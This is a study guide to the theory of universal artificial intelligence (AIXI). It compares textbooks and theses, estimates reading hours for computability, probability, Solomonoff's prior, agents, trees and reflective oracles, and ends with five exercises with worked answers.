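Leike's thesis is also free and is the only text in the table that works through the levels of all the agents discussed here. Its definition of computability for real-valued functions causes trouble at exact ties (see "What does it mean to compute a probability from below or in the limit?"), so a reader should compare it with the definitions Wyeth and colleagues use.

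The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues covers the necessary mathematics, probability, information theory and computability theory in one long background chapter. The book has 516 pages, and they describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's 2005 book. The "Critics' Reviews" on their page are the publisher's endorsements, not independent reviews. Two of the four endorsers have close ties to Hutter. Shane Legg was his doctoral student, and Jürgen Schmidhuber directs the institute where Hutter worked for six years.

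The e-book by Hutter and colleagues costs €82.99 at the German bookseller Schweitzer. The thesis *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes an adapted version of the book's first chapter for free. It also describes proofs, checked with the proof assistant HOL4, about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. These proofs may help readers who want to see every step. Readers who want to study with others can look at the online hub for AIXI researchers, whose organizers planned a reading group on the textbook, according to *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*.

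### Two routes

The hours below are rough estimates for someone who can follow a university-level proof. Numbers after a name refer to chapters, except in Simpson's notes, where they refer to sections.

| Subject | To read the statements | To check the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Sipser 3–5, Weber 7: 12–15 hours | Weber 3–8 with exercises: 70–90 hours |
| Probability | Leike 2: 3–5 hours | Durrett, through martingales: 50–70 hours |
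| Solomonoff's prior | Hutter and colleagues 3: 4–6 hours | Li and Vitányi 4–5: 30–40 hours |
| Agents | Leike 4 and the tables in 6: 6–8 hours | Leike 4–6: 30–40 hours |
| Trees | None | Simpson 6 and 8–11: 20–30 hours |
| Reflective oracles | Leike 7, without the proofs: 5–6 hours | Wyeth and colleagues, with appendices: 20–30 hours |
| **Estimated total** | **30–40 hours** | **220–300 hours** |

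On the longer route, a reader can study probability and computability in either order, but should study both before Li and Vitányi. The trees can wait until just before reflective oracles. The vocabulary changes at that point because game theorists use different words for familiar ideas. Wyeth and colleagues include a small dictionary, in which an agent is a player, a policy is a strategy and a reward is a payoff.

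A reader who already knows measure theory can subtract most of the time in the second row. Exercises account for much of the time in the first row, but skipping them loses more time than it saves, because readers who can easily follow reductions and diagonal arguments may still find them hard to invent.

### Five problems

1. At which level is the question "do programs *e* and *f* halt on exactly the same inputs?", and is it complete for that level?
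2. Let c(*e*) be the number of inputs from 0 to 99 on which program *e* halts. Is c computable? Is it lower semicomputable? How often does the natural guesser for c change its mind?
3. A 20-bit program prints an infinite sequence. How many symbols of this sequence can Solomonoff's prior M predict with a conditional probability of 1/4 or less?
4. A machine asks a reflective oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the answer is 1, it outputs 0. If the answer is 0, it outputs the result of a fair coin toss. With what probability does the oracle answer 1?
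5. A computable tree has exactly one infinite path. Must that path be computable?

**Answers**

1. It is Π2-complete. The programs halt on the same inputs if, for every *n* and *s*, there is a *t* such that if either program halts on *n* within *s* steps, both do so within *t* steps. For hardness, let *f* be a program that halts on every input. The question is then whether *e* does too.
2. It is lower semicomputable, because the number of inputs on which we have seen *e* halt never falls. The guess changes at most 100 times. It is not computable. A program that ignores its input halts on all 100 inputs or on none, so computing c would solve the halting problem.
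3. At most 10. The prior probability of the sequence's beginnings never falls below 2⁻²⁰, and each such symbol multiplies it by at most 2⁻².
4. The probability is 0. If it were some *r* above 0, the machine would output 1 with probability (1 − *r*)/2, which is less than 1/2, and the oracle would always have to answer 0. If *r* is 0, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give any answer, including always 0.
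5. Yes, if it is a tree of 0s and 1s. To find the next bit, we examine longer and longer strings in the tree until all that remain agree on it. With infinitely many branches, the answer is no. Take the sequence of all programs' halting times on input 0, with a 0 for each program that never halts. We can build a tree with this path alone by excluding every string that has a wrong positive entry, or a 0 for a program that halts within as many steps as the string has entries. The path solves the halting problem for input 0.
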